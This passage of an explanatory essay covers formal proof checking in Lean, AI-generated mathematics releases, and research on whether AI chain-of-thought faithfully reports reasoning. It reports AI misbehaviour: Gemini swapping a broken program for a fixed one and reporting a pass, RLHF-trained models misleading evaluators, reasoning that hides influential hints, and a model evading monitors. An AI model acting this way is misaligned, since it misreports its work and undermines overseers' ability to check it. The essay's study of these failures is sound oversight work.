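    (h1 : Carried)
    (h2 : Unweakened)
    (h3 : Carried → Unweakened → Holds) :
    Holds := h3 h1 h2
```

The three capitalised words stand for "the bridge carried 40 tonnes yesterday", "nothing has weakened it since" and "it will hold today". The lines labelled `h1` to `h3` are premises, and `h3` is the premise that if the other two are true, the bridge will hold. `Holds`, on the last line, is the conclusion, and `h3 h1 h2` is the proof. The proof applies `h3` to `h1`, which gives "if nothing has weakened the bridge, it will hold", and then applies that to `h2`.

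Both steps use the same rule, which lets you conclude B from "if A then B" and A. Lean has a fixed list of such rules, and a small program inside it called the *kernel* checks that every step follows one of them. If someone deletes `h2`, no proof of `Holds` will pass. Ought's judges supplied a missing premise without noticing, but the kernel can't supply one. To get his proof past the kernel, Kempe would have had to prove that his second colour swap was still legitimate after the first.

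Real proofs are far too long to write symbol by symbol, so people use commands that search for the steps, or ask an AI system to write them. Neither the commands nor the AI system has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that the proof assistant will reject an incorrect proof written by an AI system. Someone who trusts the kernel can therefore rely on a proof's validity without understanding any of it or trusting its author, much as anyone can confirm Cole's factors by multiplying them.

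### What the kernel leaves to a reader

A successful check shows that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. The checker still has to find out:

- whether the formal statement says what the arguer claims in ordinary language;
- whether its terms have their usual definitions (in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, and 1 divided by 0 is also 0);
- which axioms the proof uses, since Lean has three standard ones but anyone can add more;
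- whether the proof contains a placeholder, since Lean lets an author write `sorry` where a proof should go and gives only a warning.

A single command lists the axioms and reveals any placeholders, but someone has to read the statement and the definitions. A small slip there can empty a theorem of content. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A correct formal version says that, for every even $n > 2$,

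$$\exists p\,\exists q\;\bigl(\mathrm{Prime}(p)\wedge\mathrm{Prime}(q)\wedge p+q=n\bigr).$$

Suppose the translator instead writes

$$\exists p\,\exists q\;\bigl(\mathrm{Prime}(p)\wedge\mathrm{Prime}(q)\;\rightarrow\;p+q=n\bigr).$$

The two formulas look almost the same, but the faulty one requires the equation to hold only if $p$ and $q$ are prime, when it should also require them to be prime. Choosing $p = q = 4$ proves the faulty formula, because 4 isn't prime and a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. Lean accepts this proof in one line, although mathematicians have been unable to prove Goldbach's actual conjecture for more than two and a half centuries.

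The argument "Lean has verified this formula, so Goldbach was right" is mistaken, even though the kernel worked correctly. It needs the unstated premise that if the formula is true, so is the conjecture. That premise is the trivial conditional again, and checking it is no easier than proving the conjecture.

A checker can catch this fault by changing the claim to one that should be false and seeing whether it can still be proved. For example, 11 is not the sum of two primes, but the fault lets someone "prove" that it is by choosing 4 and 4. A related fault is a set of conditions that nothing can meet. Asking for one example that meets them all will expose it.

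### How often translations go wrong

Experts often make translation mistakes. *ReForm* (Guoxin Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that human experts had made errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the formal statements in the test sets it examined.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examines a widely used set of problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, written in both English and Lean. Other researchers had reported success rates of 97% for translating problems and 69% for proving them. If the two were independent, a system doing both should solve about 67%. The best combination of translator and prover solved about 36%, counting a problem as solved only if the formal proof matched the original question. More than half the problems had discrepancies between their English and Lean versions, which caused much of the shortfall. After Ospanov and colleagues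 corrected the set, the best score rose to 70%.

These figures don't show how often the statement of a new research result is wrong. Competition problems should be easier to translate because they are short and use standard definitions, but a famous result gets more readers than a single problem in a test set.

If the same AI system writes the statement and the proof, it can make the proof easier by changing the statement. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) warns that many newcomers to Lean trust an AI-written proof once the file compiles, and suggests keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to confirm that the finished proofs prove those statements. A person can then read a short file of statements that the AI can't change unnoticed.

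### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in an evaluation and released 722 of the resulting manuscripts on 6 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, which would be about 156 if each family has one main result. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were released without full verification.

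OpenAI says some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems. It has promised to fix them quickly, keep the earlier versions public, and withdraw anything it can't repair.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, and others clarified hypotheses, the conditions a theorem depends on, so the premises of some manuscripts had apparently been unclear. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspects that people will find more errors. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only the problems OpenAI acknowledged within a day.

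Independent confirmation is slower. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group said its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that "we're pretty sure" it is a proof, because it has a Lean certificate, but that almost nobody seemed to have understood any of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years, told him the manuscript read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Anyone relying on the certificate still needs to read the formal statement, including its definition of a hard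 problem.

In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Bad writing doesn't make a proof wrong, but without a Lean version, readers have little besides the text to judge it by.

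Formalising a proof can now take much less time than understanding it. OpenAI says it disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be, on 16 October and had a Lean version the next day. The Bulgarian report *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (Dir.bg, 2026) says that three specialists in the field will lead the outside review and that OpenAI will pay for a conference on the claim.

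### What the Navier–Stokes proof covers

The Navier–Stokes claim of 8 September shows why the exact statement matters. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a smooth three-dimensional flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. In C and D, a smooth flow can break down, and a smooth outside force may act on it.

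Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims C and D and that its solution includes an outside force. That is enough under the institute's rules. But a headline saying that fluids can "blow up" suggests something stronger, because a breakdown under an outside force doesn't show that a fluid would break down without one. Someone reading the Lean file would also want to confirm that it requires the force to be smooth, because a violent enough force would make the claim much less interesting.

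OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof. GPT-6 Astra, another of the company's models, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the proof needed "some serious re-writing" before it could help the field.

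Anders Hansen's team then found that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the formal statement is right, the theorem holds, because it needs only one correct proof. But the written argument could still contain an error that affects anyone who uses its methods. The Clay institute has said only that the problem has "apparently" been solved and that the proof needs review.

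### The case for formal proof as oversight

In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), the AI researcher Brando Miranda argues that formal proof is a practical form of scalable oversight. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state but has a proof too long and difficult for most people to audit. If the proof is in Lean, a person only has to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem. Miranda accepts that translating a statement into Lean is hard and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. But he thinks that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, and that expert review can't keep up as AI systems' arguments become increasingly superhuman.

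Max von Hippel and a co-author are more cautious in *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs*, a LessWrong post about verifying software. They describe asking an early version of Google's Gemini to test a sorting program that they had deliberately broken. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that it passed. A formal proof can go wrong in the same way if it is about a tidier copy of the program. A proof is also of little use if it assumes the thing in doubt, such as that the program will finish when the worry is that it might run forever.

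They also give reasons to distrust the software doing the checking. ACL2, another proof assistant, lets a user declare a piece of code trusted, and they used this to make ACL2 accept that 1 + 1 = 3. The developers of Agda, a third system, keep a list of bugs that allow a proof of a false statement, from which any other statement can be proved. When the post appeared, the list had 9 open and 74 closed entries.

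Cook plays down this danger because a wrong proof would have to exploit an unknown bug by chance. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but less so about an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs, since training could teach it to look for such bugs. One commenter on the post knew of no hole in Lean's kernel but noted that a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. Comparator is meant to withstand attempts to cheat.

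The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Von Hippel and his co-author are themselves working on formally verified software, and both sides think a person must check the statement. They disagree about how much work that takes. Fermat's theorem is close to the best case, because it fits on one line and uses ideas people learn at school. For a reactor's control program, a full statement would have to describe the chip, the compiler and how the reactor heats up, and could be as hard to review as the program. Miranda seems right about old conjectures with standard definitions. A specification that an AI system has just written is a much worse case. There, the checker would do better to write the main statement without the AI's help, as the same commenter does, because the checker's own mistakes will at least not be deliberate.

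### Premises about the world

Outside mathematics, a proof can depend on premises that no kernel can check, even when the statement it proves is clear. Cook once looked at collision-avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme. The software had been formally verified to work if, for example, two objects flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. The guarantee was valid, but real drones don't fly at exactly constant speeds or matching altitudes.

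The argument for the heart drugs would pass too. In Lean, its crucial step would be a premise:

$$\forall d\;\bigl(\mathrm{SuppressesExtraBeats}(d)\rightarrow\mathrm{ReducesDeaths}(d)\bigr).$$

The kernel will confirm that "flecainide reduces deaths" follows from this and "flecainide suppresses extra beats". It would have given the same result in 1985 as it would today, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. In Lean, `ReducesDeaths` is just a name, with no connection to any patient. Formalising the argument would at least have made the premise explicit, so that a cardiologist could question it.

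In policy, some premises are also value judgments. Lean could verify every calculation in Nicholas Stern's case for early action on climate change, but not whether his discount rate gives the right weight to people who aren't born yet. Stating a claim precisely doesn't show whether it is true, even if love itself could in principle be expressed mathematically, as Miranda suggests.

Proving anything about an AI system's intentions is harder still. To prove that a system doesn't intend to deceive its users, someone would first have to define deception in terms of the numbers inside the system or the text it produces. They might define it as asserting something that the system's internal state represents as false. The proof would then have to assume that researchers can read that internal state correctly and make some assumption about the situations the system will meet. The definition would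 also have to cover what people mean by deception, and this one misses cases where a system misleads someone by choosing among true statements. The kernel would check neither the definition nor the assumptions, so anyone who wants to know what the system is trying to do has to look at other evidence, such as its behaviour or the reasoning it writes down.

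## Reading an AI system's stated reasoning

Most leading language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. A checker can read this text as an argument and judge its reasons by any of the methods described so far, whatever produced them. Or the checker can read it as a report of how the model reached its answer. A report also has to be *faithful*, meaning that its reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

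Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a bridge will hold and mentions that the mayor is sure it will. The model says yes and cites that morning's inspection of the piers. This is a good argument if the inspectors did their job, but it is an unfaithful report of the model's reasoning if the model would have agreed with the mayor whatever the inspectors found. If the model had instead written that it said yes to avoid contradicting the mayor, it would have given a faithful report of a very weak argument.

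### Which use a checker needs

To check whether a proof works, a reader needs only the argument. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution *legible* if a reader can verify it. They point out that an output can be legible without explaining how the model reasoned, and vice versa.

The checker needs the report to predict what the model will do next. For example, a model that defers to the mayor will also approve the next bridge he likes, even if the inspectors condemn it. Developers need the report to find out whether a model did badly on a test deliberately, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an honest one. Anyone who stops checking an argument halfway and trusts the model's judgment for the rest also relies on the report.

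### How the deciding premise goes missing

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model nearly always answered no. In the example they print, its stated reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. They asked separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. The same reasoning should have led to yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example printed for this question, its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

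Either answer might pass on its own, but both seem to share a leaning towards "no" that neither text mentions. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of such leanings in models' internal states before the models had written any reasoning, which suggests that some of the text justifies an answer already chosen. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls such reasoning *post-hoc* and describes a test for it, in which researchers cut the text off after each sentence and ask the model for an answer. Once the answer stops changing, the remaining sentences probably made no difference to it. Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since someone who sees the answer at once may then write down the real reason.

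A model can also skip a step. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competition problem that asks for which positive integers $n$ there are positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n.$$

The model found that $n = 1$ works. It tried one combination for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger $n$, but the text contains no such examination. The answer is correct, and the missing proof is short. If $n = 2$, all three numbers must be divisible by 3, and if $n$ is larger, all three must be even. Dividing them by 3 or by 2 gives a smaller solution, and this step can't be repeated forever.

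A patient checker can find the gap in the text's argument, and the same model marked the step invalid in a separate chat. The text is harder to interpret as a report of how the model reached its answer, because the model may have guessed or may have done some of the work without writing it down.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't tell what settled a model's answer, so they plant a reason of their own and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test like this:

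1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Work out the share of those cases in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The design goes back to 2023, when, by Young's account, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed cues they didn't mention, such as an answer suggested by an authority or a pattern in the position of the right answers. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

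Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, judged by Claude (%) | Acknowledged, second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
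| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The results in the second row depend heavily on what the judge counts as an acknowledgement. A model can mention the professor in passing and then present its answer as its own work. A search for the word "professor" counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for reliance on the professor doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in the Anthropic study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard and changes to the model may all have contributed. A checker can use these rates to rank models within one study, but not to decide how far to trust a particular text. Scores in Young's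 study ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did no better overall.

Which text the checker sees also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Users often see little or nothing beyond the answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives outside developers summaries of the reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default.

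### When nobody plants anything

Arcuschin and colleagues used their reversed questions to test for unfaithful reasoning without giving the model a hint. They asked each question in 4,834 pairs ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model answered one version correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other and the errors fitted a general leaning towards yes or no. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, on only two pairs (0.04%).

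In the Anthropic study, this same model did not mention three-quarters of the hints that influenced it. The results are compatible because the Anthropic study counted only cases in which something had influenced the model, whereas this one counted all pairs. Few things may influence a model on ordinary questions, even if it seldom reports the ones that do.

The rates are low partly because the researchers removed ambiguous questions. An earlier version of the study, which kept more of them, gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The test works only on questions with a definite answer and detects only leanings towards yes or no. Some apparent unfaithfulness might come from a model recalling different facts when the wording changes, but in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models used the same facts and changed the argument.

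### Unfaithful or only incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that stated reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, and any summary in sentences must leave most of them out.

The researchers took reasoning texts that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the text had influenced some of the answers. They also sampled many answers per question and measured how often at least one text mentioned the hint. For one small Google model and the hint about a professor, this figure approached 90% with 16 answers per question. For hints in data tags, it hardly rose as more answers were sampled.

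The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. A model that mentions the hint in only 13.4% of attempts would, if the attempts were independent, do so at least once in 16 attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.134)^{16} \approx 0.90.$$

A checker normally reads one text, so the rate for a single attempt matters more. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make everything else in the text false. They also show that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer partly through the written reasoning. The mayor's opinion may have led the model to the inspection report, which may then have helped it reach "yes". But for a checker, an incomplete account has the same fault as an argument with a missing premise, and the missing part may have decided the answer.

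### Training for readable solutions

Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, had to write convincing solutions that were correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. A smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, then trained the prover using the verifier's scores.

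Let $v$ be the verifier's score, and let $q$ be 1 if the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 otherwise. The reward $r$ has to satisfy

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \text{ if } v_1 > v_2.$$

The first condition prevents a helpful prover from gaining by being wrong and persuasive. The second lets it gain by making a correct solution easier for the verifier to accept.

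As the prover was trained against a small model, people working under time pressure judged its helpful solutions more accurately and its sneaky, incorrect ones less accurately. A prover trained only to be right solved more problems, but people found its solutions difficult to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the performance lost by training for legibility a *legibility tax*. The method needs an answer key, and success on school mathematics may not carry over to problems that nobody can solve. It also improves the text only as an argument, because the reward does not depend on how the prover found its solution.

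### Training that makes errors convincing

Rewarding a model for approval can teach it to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. When this reward was imperfect, models learned to exploit weaknesses in the people evaluating them and to persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

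For comparison, the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test. It became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Its explanations on the question-answering task were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure", which is reasonable when the argument doesn't establish the answer. Rewarding correctness alone made solutions hard to check in both studies, but rewarding approval is worse for a checker because it hides the problem.

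Training also affects how well a model's stated reasoning reports what led to its answer. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to follow hints that were usually right, even when they were wrong, and it seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training made the model mention the hints much more often, and one of them also made it better at resisting wrong hints. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who train models to score well on mentioning hints may get models that do so without reporting their reasons any better.

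*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly designed rewards to a list of training practices that could make a model's reasoning less informative. The list also includes penalising a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning and accidentally letting the reasoning affect the grade. These last two practices give a model an incentive to write reasoning that the grader scores highly.

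### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

Companies now use other AI models to check their systems' reasoning for signs of misconduct. This requires the text to be *monitorable*, meaning that the reader can infer from it a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. A text can leave out a great deal and still be monitorable.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which a monitor sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything, and then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced it.

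Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer, but it remained on health questions that tested whether a patient's opinion influenced the answer. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

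Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. When the text was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Astra could sometimes evade monitors in tests that instructed it to do so.

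OpenAI has not established the cause of Astra's greater control. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly, and it doubts that the model's architecture is the explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by that architecture, *looped Transformers*, mainly because other companies might copy and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on.

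OpenAI says that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. The system card mentions monitoring the model's internal activity, and *confessions*, in which a model reports its own misconduct. A confession is also a report by the model, so it too may be unfaithful. Monitoring what the model does avoids this problem and catches many destructive actions, but it is hard to tell from actions alone whether a model failed a test on purpose.

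### Reasoning that the task requires

Some researchers are less worried about imperfect reasoning text, because a model may have to write down the parts that matter. Similarly, most people need to write out their working to multiply two ten-digit numbers, so others can read it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. OpenAI reports that Astra also did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required.

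This is a good reason to keep reading the text, but the protection is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of necessity and reports failures at all three levels tested. Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning than they used to. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in the system card, suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

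An AI system may not need any intermediate steps to use the premise that decides its answer. Agreeing with the mayor takes a single step, and so does copying a professor's answer. The need to write out intermediate steps should therefore expose a long calculation or an elaborate plan much more reliably than a bias.

### Looking for gaps in the text

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for finding reasons to doubt an answer than for certifying it. Reasoning with no visible flaws may still omit what decided the answer.

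In *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model*, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tried to find the omissions automatically. A smaller model reads the reasoning up to some point and predicts the next sentence, and another model judges whether the prediction captures the content of the real one. If steps are missing, the predictions should fail more often. The method almost perfectly separated complete texts from those with random passages deleted. It also did well on a harder test, where the researchers removed passages about a secret flaw that the reasoning model had been told to put in a program. The deletions were artificial, though, and the programs were simple.

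The method finds jumps to which the smaller model assigns a low probability. It would miss the step from "the bridge carried 40 tonnes yesterday" to "it will hold today", because nearly every reader supplies the missing premise without noticing.

A model's reasoning sometimes mentions the gap. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked a premise needed for the answer. Most of the models raised the possibility early in their reasoning that the question might be unsolvable, but they seldom declined to answer. A checker who can see the reasoning should look for places where it expresses doubt about having enough information, and find out whether anything later resolved the doubt.

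## Deciding what to believe when the checks run out

At some point the checker runs out of time, money or understanding and still has to accept or reject the conclusion. It then helps to ask how likely the argument is to contain an undetected mistake, and how far to trust whoever supplied it.

### When a flaw is likelier than the disaster

Suppose a report calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and let $A$ mean that the argument is sound. Then

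$$\Pr(X) = \Pr(X \mid A)\Pr(A) + \Pr(X \mid \neg A)\Pr(\neg A).$$

If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, this gives

$$\Pr(X) \approx 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The possible flaw accounts for 99.9% of it, so refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total risk.

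The correction matters only for extreme figures. It would have made almost no difference if the report had put the risk at 10%. A report that calls a disaster impossible has shown only that $\Pr(X \mid A) = 0$. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No human argument has a chance of error anywhere near that low.

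The same goes for the false-acceptance bounds in formal protocols. Guan and colleagues' bound of about one in a trillion assumes that the program carries out the protocol correctly. If the chance of a bug that lets false results through is one in 10,000, the bug is a hundred million times more likely than a false acceptance by bad luck.

### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by looking separately at its background theory, its model of the case and its calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test got the model wrong. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's error was in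 the theory. He calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old when nobody knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. Both he and the bomb designers relied on a premise they had not written down, and he could hardly have identified his at the time.

Retractions give a rough lower limit on the share of papers with serious flaws. One analysis estimated that between one and ten papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Other serious flaws go unnoticed, so a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is a rather favorable assumption about the report.

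Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. Before physicists started a collider at Brookhaven in New York, a safety analysis put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived constant, similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. People would find the Earth intact even in a universe where such collisions usually destroy planets, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The two repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny, but their repair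 depends on a complicated model of how planets form.

A second argument helps if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Three arguments support the claim that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be safe. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown whether they are dangerous. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, any that could quickly destroy the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. These three share some of the same physics, so the chance that all three fail is higher.

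### The number that is hardest to get

The remaining term, $\Pr(X \mid \neg A)$, is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues estimate how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider, supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

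Someone could use this reasoning to forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, an entry on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes a related complaint about arguments that assign an implausible claim a modest probability without new evidence, then rely on the enormous stakes. It argues that such claims need extensive argument first.

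That complaint applies to the worked example, where the answer depends on an assumed one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. A bad argument for safety is not evidence of danger, so if the argument fails, the checker should go back to the estimate they would have made without it. If that estimate was also one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion. The formula is most useful for showing the checker what to find out next, which here is whether there was any reason to fear the experiment before anyone wrote the report.

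It also leaves room for a premise that nobody has listed. The engineer added up the doubts about her written premises and was at least 97% sure that the bridge would hold. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that she has forgotten something important and that, if she has, the bridge has a 10% chance of failing. She can then add half a percentage point to the risk without knowing what the forgotten premise is.

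### Relying on someone else's reasons

A checker who can't judge the argument can try to judge its source. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believes relativity is correct, but his struggles with calculus suggest he could never follow the case for it. He argues that such beliefs are rational if he has good reasons to think somebody else has good reasons for them. He adds that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs.

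Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient who asks a family doctor to recommend a cardiologist has only made the chain longer. People can easily build chains of AI systems that never reach the evidence, for example by trusting a model's argument because a second model approved it, and trusting the second because a third gave it a high score. The chain has to end with a person who followed the argument, a proof assistant's kernel, or a result such as a count of deaths.

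*Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) reports that the philosopher Thomas Grundmann goes further, holding that once we learn what an authority believes, we should stop using our own reasoning on the question. The paper criticises this way of thinking for suggesting a natural ranking of people by intelligence. Grundmann's rule would be a bad one for a checker. A lorry driver should defer to the engineer about steel, but not about whether a barge hit the pier last night if the driver saw it happen. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may come up with a devastating objection, but thinks only an expert can judge its value. That is often true, but anyone could check the driver's objection by looking at the pier.

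### Five kinds of evidence about a source

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, and each changes somewhat when the expert is an AI system.

| Evidence | Human expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in argument | Answers objections that the rival can't answer | The same, but fluency means even less |
| Agreement | Other experts reach the same view | Other models may have learned from the same text |
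| Appraisals | Degrees, posts, colleagues' opinions | Test scores, experts' reviews, other models' grades |
| Interests | Fees, funding, reputation | No salary, but training rewards and a developer with something to sell |
| Track record | Past claims that turned out to be right | Long, but mostly on questions with known answers |

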